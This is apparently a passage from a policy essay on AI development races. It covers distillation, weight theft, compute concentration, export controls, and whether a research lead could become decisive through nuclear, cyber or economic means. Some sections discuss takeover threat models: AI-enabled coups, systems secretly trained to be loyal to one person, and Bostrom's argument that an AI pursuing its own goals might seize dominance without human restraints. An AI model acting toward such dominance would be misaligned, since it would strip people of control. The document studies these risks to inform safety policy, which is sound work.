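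Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. After its Llama 4 model disappointed, Meta set up a new laboratory in the summer of 2025 and recruited heavily from its rivals. By April 2026, it was about two months behind the leaders. Meta also had far more chips than most companies, so we can't credit the new staff with all of the recovery. Fewer ideas may spread this way as copies take over more of the research, because copies can't resign and fewer people will know how everything works.

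*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further. Distillation is attractive because the follower needs to obtain a difficult answer only once and can then train on it repeatedly.

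People disagree about how much of China's progress came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer. A recent delay at the Chinese company Z.AI is more informative. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The article attributes this to an anonymous source and doesn't estimate how much of the delay the blocking caused.

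Followers seem to need much less compute to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored almost as well, 148 against 150. If frontier efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, it would explain only about a 1.5-fold saving over those months. Distillation could account for much of the rest, but so could tuning the model to do well on benchmarks.

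A follower could also steal the weights. A model with 10 trillion parameters, like the one in Dean's forecast, would fill about 10 terabytes if each parameter took one byte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 22 hours. In 2024, researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to attack the systems that store weights. The thief would get the leader's automated researchers without having to train them, which would close the gap in models that day. The gap could then reopen because the thief would still lack the leader's chips. In *AI 2027*, China steals the American company's model and still progresses more slowly for this reason.

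Finally, a follower can get close to the front by buying more chips, though that may not keep it there. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main rivals. In July 2025, its Grok 4 scored about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored higher, although Epoch's speculative estimates suggest that training Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation.

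### What widens a lead

The leader can close some of these routes by keeping its methods secret. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions in METR's report was that the information could speed up other developers. This suggests the company thinks its rivals lack the information and could use it quickly.

Keeping the best model internal protects a lead more than keeping a written secret does. Rivals who can't query the model can't distil it or use it to speed up their own research, and they may not know what has become possible. The leader's staff and copies still get the full benefit.

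This costs the leader revenue, which it needs to buy chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. If each company's chip supply grew as fast as its revenue, Anthropic's would nearly triple relative to OpenAI's every year.

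That hasn't happened so far. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI committed to roughly tripling its own in 2026, so Anthropic gains only about a third on OpenAI each year. Chips and data centres are in short supply, which limits how much a company can spend on them. Todd also notes that competition from open models pushes prices down. Followers who stay close therefore reduce the income that would let the leader pull away.

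A company can get some of both by selling its second-best model and keeping the best one for itself. This works only while the second-best model is better than what rivals sell. If rivals were two months behind, the company could hold back its best model for about two months before customers had an equally good alternative to the one it sells.

### What diminishing returns do to a lead

With the central values from earlier (a λ of 0.5 and a labour exponent of 0.55), a developer running ten times as many copies as a rival does research only 1.9 times as fast.

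Diminishing returns also help a follower whose only disadvantage is that it started later. When ideas get harder to find, the leader works on harder problems than the follower, so the follower moves faster with the same resources. This is why the gap in the earlier table closes. If AI progress compounds instead, the leader always moves faster. Premise 6 therefore depends heavily on premise 4.

A follower with fewer chips is in a worse position. More chips let a company run more copies and more experiments. If it divides them in the same proportions, the two exponents add up, 0.275 for the copies and 0.45 for the experiments:

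relative speed = (ratio of chips)^0.725

A company with half the leader's chips would progress about 60 per cent as fast from the same starting point, and one with a tenth would progress 19 per cent as fast. In the central case, the leader makes its software a thousand times more efficient in about nine months. A follower with half the chips would need about 15 months to do the same. If it also started six months later, it would finish about 12 months behind, doubling its initial lag even though both companies faced the same diminishing returns.

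If software eventually reaches a limit, even this follower would catch up in software, but the leader could still run twice as many copies.

### Who has the chips

Once every serious developer has capable copies, research labour is no longer scarce, and their ranking depends mostly on compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI says Google had the most because it designs its own chips. Microsoft came second with just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, followed by Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with just over 1 million.

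All other owners, including every Chinese company, held the remaining 29 per cent. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but the study covered only a fraction of the world's machines. The location of chips also doesn't reliably show who uses them, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the best models, but Epoch AI points out that they own very little hardware and rent chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google also competes with both. If automated research became valuable enough, the owners might prefer to use the chips themselves, though contracts would limit how quickly they could take them back.

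Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A developer can therefore still grow much faster than the world's supply by taking chips from other uses. OpenAI's share could grow at most seven- to tenfold before it was using all the world's AI compute. As the leading developers together approach that limit, one can grow faster than the supply only by outbidding another.

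World computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so we can also express a share of compute as a delay. At that rate, a company with half the leader's chips will have as many as the leader has now in seven months, and one with a tenth will need 23 months, though the leader will have more by then.

### What export controls change

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent them in other countries. On 15 November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop this, which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres using these chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Exporters also need licences to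 send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. A developer's newest model is on average half an interval old, so a one-year interval would raise that age from three months to six. Moonshot's average lag would then grow by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

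Others expect a change of similar size. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on China's position, puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. He notes that Chinese developers are losing access to smuggled chips, rented chips and American models' answers at the same time, which makes it harder to replace one with another.

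The rule may also give American developers more chips. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are already looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Each such transfer widens the ratio both by taking chips from the follower and by giving them to the leader.

Chinese developers have several ways to respond. Z.AI claims that its latest model, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times as large. Parekh expects Huawei's chips to replace some of Nvidia's. The number of Chinese developers also makes them harder to restrain. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If one company falls behind, another may take its place, and the best of dozens can be much closer to the frontier than the average. But dozens of companies sharing a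 limited supply of chips each have few, which would be a serious weakness if automated research needs a large concentration of compute. The Chinese government could respond by pooling the chips in one project.

Export controls have the most effect if software alone drives the acceleration, because the chips that matter are then the ones that already exist. Forethought expects such an acceleration to happen first in the United States and thinks it could leave one company far ahead. It also finds it fairly plausible that software will improve rapidly at first but slow after a roughly thousandfold gain, when further progress requires better chips and more factories. Followers would then have time to catch up in software. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence because they help make chips, and China's ability to build factories quickly could matter more than its current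 shortage of chips.

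## When a lead becomes decisive, and what that does to a race

The step from a lead to power over rivals (premise 7) is the least likely in the argument to be proportional. A small edge decides some conflicts, but in others one side can be a thousand times richer and still not get its way.

In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described how a small edge can be decisive. In a battle where every ship can fire at every enemy ship, the larger fleet fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. Lanchester concluded that a fleet's strength is the quality of its ships times the square of their number. If 1,000 ships fight 800 equally good ones to the end, 600 of the 1,000 survive and none of the 800 do. Real battles follow this rule only roughly, but it suggests a limit to what research can do for a military, because weapons must be four times as good to make up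 for having half as many, and making more of them takes factories.

Nuclear weapons make a lead less decisive. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written about AI and nuclear deterrence, pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but little ability to make it give way on anything it cares about. A nuclear-armed state is most secure when it has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider the threat of such retaliation central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

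A simple calculation shows how sharp the threshold can be. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, each with the same independent chance of surviving an attack, getting past any defences and hitting a city.

| Chance that each warhead gets through | Expected hits | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | practically zero |
| 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 97% |

Going from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would be a huge technical achievement, but the attacker would still almost certainly lose a city. After another tenfold improvement, to 0.1 per cent, the attacker would more likely than not come through unharmed. In reality the chances aren't independent, since one submarine that escapes can carry as many as 200 warheads.

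Specialists disagree about whether cutting 30 hits to three would be worth anything. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think even a few hits would be unacceptable, so the attacker would gain nothing useful, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Research can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much damage a country's leaders would accept.

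### The American nuclear monopoly

For four years, only the United States had the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon built until then. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. It also rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

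One reason is that the United States had the technology but very few weapons. According to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the country had nine bombs in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948, none of them assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effect of the American plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not think it would force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

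American leaders were also unwilling to attack. Winter-Levy says they didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. They also thought they had more time. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks the United States may have been able to turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting dominance, for example by building up its arsenal and threatening to destroy any rival's nuclear industry. Governments hold back from such plans because of moral limits, uncertainty and internal disagreements. He argues that an AI pursuing its own goals might have none of these restraints.

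The American nuclear monopoly is a single case, and we can't tell from it whether the United States was unable to dominate or just unwilling. An AI lead could be more decisive, because a company can put a new model on all its chips within days and wouldn't spend years with only a handful of copies. But America's main rivals now have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union didn't in 1948, and that could make an AI lead less decisive.

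### Why a research lead might be enough

Bostrom's argument depends mainly on how fast AI improves. Competing projects are usually at least a few months apart, so if AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, one project would probably finish its takeoff before the next one started. Its system might then be far better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing technology. Forethought now considers a takeoff that fast very unlikely, partly because training a new model takes time.

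Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slower takeoff could be enough. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Kokotajlo estimated a more than 30 per cent chance that one project would gain the ability to dominate.

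A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. When most ideas are public, they speed up the follower too, so the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start might keep a large enough lead. A 30 per cent share is at least twice OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

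As a rough check, the central 6.7-fold speed-up worked out earlier would turn a six-month head start into a lead worth 3.4 years of software progress at the old pace, and the optimistic 48-fold speed-up would turn it into 24 years. Both fall short of Kokotajlo's 30 years, and they count only progress in AI software, which the leader would still have to turn into weapons. The lead could exceed 30 years if progress kept accelerating, so this step again depends on whether gains compound.

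A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that once AI and robots can do all work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as an economy gets bigger:

output after time *t* = *Y* / (1 − *k* × *Y* × *t*)

Here *Y* is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output, and the rest of the world trades as a single bloc. The country's share reaches 86 per cent when its output has grown tenfold, and 98 per cent when its output has grown a hundredfold. If both economies grew at the same steady rate, the share would stay at 60 per cent.

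The threshold for this route is half of world output, because a country below it would fall behind if the others traded with one another. The United States produces about a quarter today. Britain's share grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. But it notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

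Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms use them. Workers in Germany might use an American model to learn how to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but it would give up a lot of income. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks would largely stop once AI systems did all the secret research, because no human spy could join them. That may protect the methods, but it wouldn't stop a rival from buying a robot and taking it apart.

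A single company would have a harder time. In Forethought's example, the company acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before a rival catches up. To pass the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world, it would have to double those assets every month. Forethought expects doubling to take about a year at first, although it has since said that faster doubling is more plausible after a large software explosion.

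Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled when a temporary lead becomes permanent, using thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs, and lengthening the head start from three months to two years barely changed that. But when investment could move quickly, the longer head start raised from 46 to 62 per cent the share of runs in which the leader became 100 times richer within 20 years. Nearly all of those runs assumed that a lead in AI technology widens by itself. The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't forecasts. The model also leaves open whether wealth would bring military power, and North Korea is a good reason to doubt that it would.

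### Cyber operations, missile defence and submarines

To disarm a nuclear rival, a state must find and destroy all the rival's weapons, disable the systems that order them to launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Research would help with all three, but each also needs things that copies can't provide quickly.

**Cyber operations** need the fewest factories. Copies can search for software flaws around the clock, and the company or state that owns them can use the flaws almost at once. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems. But the American one has more than 150 parts, some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister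 that may tell their commanders to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia had a Cold War system designed to retaliate automatically.

A cyberattack might therefore give the attacker some time but would probably not disarm its rival. The advantage could also be brief. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography within months of each other, and defenders can use similar models to look for flaws in their own systems.

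**Missile defence** is mostly a problem of cost. Missiles from Russia or China reach the United States in under 30 minutes, and cheap decoys can fly alongside the warheads. Winter-Levy cites a proposed American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could reverse the cost advantage of missiles over missile defence. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence costs ten times as much as attack. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the leader could afford more interceptors than its rival could afford missiles. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

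Pimpale's figures make that look difficult. At the two rocket companies he examined, production took 31 to 51 per cent of spending, so even if research and administration became free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. He notes that production also includes a lot of engineering, and some parts cost far more to design and test than to make. If AI also halved production costs, total costs would fall roughly four- to sixfold, still less than his example needs for defence to break even. The leader would also have to build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors, and its rival would see this happening.

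**Submarine detection** requires both research and a very large building programme. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Pimpale suggests that radar satellites could spot the faint wakes submarines leave, and that laser satellites could find submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines. Copies could interpret the data and design the satellites and drones, but somebody would have to build them.

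The hiding side can respond fairly cheaply, for example by playing submarine recordings underwater. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine". It is also reassuring that from the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

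Even imperfect detection could be dangerous. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it can retaliate. Small arsenals are much easier to threaten. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent and normally has only one on patrol, so an attacker would need to find just that one.

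Missile defence and submarine detection would take years to develop and be visible from outside, so rivals would have time to build more missiles or quieter submarines. Winter-Levy worries that a state's analysis of data it already collects could instead improve suddenly and in secret. If AI gave the leader new abilities faster than its rivals could adapt, the rivals' weapons could be vulnerable for short periods. But to exploit this, the leader would have to trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because of it.

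### Power at home

Taking power inside one's own country may require a much smaller lead. A group that controls the government doesn't have to defeat the army, and no one can deter it with a nuclear strike. When Kokotajlo writes about a company gaining a decisive advantage, he imagines it capturing the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than fighting it.

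People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and their coup collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could mean a leader needs fewer people to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also warns that someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to them, or could have sole access to systems that are very good at hacking, persuasion and planning.

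For this kind of power, the important gap is between the group and the institutions meant to restrain it. A company two months ahead of its competitors might have AI years ahead of what the courts and legislature use. How much this matters depends on how much of the police, army and civil service runs on AI. Today a company still needs many people to obey it even if it has the best model, and the government can shut off its data centres.

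### How beliefs about returns affect a race

A developer has to decide how much safety work to do before it knows how decisive a lead would be. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this choice. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI is safe and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster for everyone.

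*Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most safety the leader can afford is:

safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5. The follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it just under a 30 per cent chance of winning safely. But it gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win gives it a 50 per cent chance of a safe outcome that it values 0.6 times as much as its own safe win. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

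Steeply diminishing returns from adding copies would change both numbers in this formula. They would shrink the lead a developer gets from having more chips, which leaves less room for safety. But they would also make the winner less likely to be able to dominate everyone else, so losing would matter less and enmity should fall. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

It also assumes that every unit of safety takes away a full unit of speed, but diminishing returns make the loss smaller. Suppose a developer moves half its copies from making AI more capable to making it safer. If progress were proportional to the number of copies, its pace would halve. With the central exponent of 0.275, it keeps 83 per cent of its pace. Over a year, a leader six months ahead of an equally fast rival would lose about two months of its lead, instead of all six. If it also moved half its experiment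 compute, it would lose nearly five months.

A leader who expects proportional returns has two reasons to neglect safety, because moving copies to safety work would slow its progress more and losing the race could be permanent. If it expects steeply diminishing returns instead, it can assign many copies to safety while slowing down only modestly. But safety research has diminishing returns too, so the first copies assigned to it would probably be much more useful than the last.

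A rival's decision to attack depends on its own beliefs. Suppose it thinks domination by the leader would be ten times as bad as the retaliation for sabotaging the leader's data centres, and that sabotage would work half the time. Sabotage then seems worthwhile if the rival puts the chance of domination above 20 per cent. A leader who thinks the chance is 5 per cent might not expect the attack. Differences between the two sides' beliefs could therefore be as dangerous as high returns.

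A rival who expects AI progress to be self-reinforcing would also want to act early. Sytsma tested strong measures to hold back a leader that was already five times richer. They prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 per cent of the runs with it.

Steeply diminishing returns to extra copies should make both sides more willing to pause or make a deal, since neither expects to gain as much from winning. But they also make cheating more effective, since a secret project with a tenth of the chips would still progress nearly a fifth as fast as a full-sized one.

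### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They expect states to spy on a rival's bid for dominance and sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none should try to gain dominance. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction. According to Perry World House, the strategy is meant to prevent a crisis in which a state attacks first because a rival is about to build superintelligent AI.

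In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation against a state that attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues propose attacking a state over something it is developing, which is closer to preventive war and could reward whoever strikes first.

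Jason Ross Arnold raised a more practical objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which is that spies might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake harmless research for one and start a needless conflict. The risk is especially serious for a software explosion, which would need no new data centres and might look like ordinary work from outside. Deterrence by sabotage would probably work better against an acceleration that depended on new chips, since satellites can detect construction sites. But that kind of acceleration would also leave more time to negotiate.

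### Policies that depend on these numbers

Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving and what is slowing it down. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, as the American nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors. If progress could speed up tenfold within months, annual reports would come too late.

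Armstrong and colleagues found a possible drawback to openness. In their model, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it has to give up to win. That is a reason to send detailed reports to a regulator instead of publishing them. It is a weaker objection to sharing information between countries, because the teams in the model can't make agreements, as countries can. Kokotajlo and co-authors proposed such sharing in *AI 2040*, a 2026 plan for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, the plan imagines the United States and China being extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

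Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular kinds of automated research. A government could do this by limiting the number of research copies or the compute for experiments. The table shows how fast software progress would be after a 90 per cent cut to either one, using the three sets of exponents from earlier and assuming the company can't switch the freed chips to the other use.

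| Case | Pace with 90% fewer copies | Pace with 90% less experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 81% | 20% |
| Central | 53% | 35% |
| Optimistic | 28% | 50% |

Limiting the copies would achieve very little if they duplicate much of one another's work and experiments are scarce, but it would be a stronger policy than limiting experiments if the optimistic values are right. A regulator that doesn't know the exponents would be safer limiting both. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

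A leader could also use part of its lead to work on safety. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) considers a leading company that is two to nine months ahead and willing to use much of that time to make its systems safe, without much help from governments. Whether this would work depends on which rival the company is worried about. The best American developers have recently been about two months apart, so a company that put half its copies on safety for a year would lose its whole lead over the others. The average American lead over China has been about seven months, so roughly five would remain. An agreement among the American companies would therefore make a year of extra safety work possible even if China took no part.
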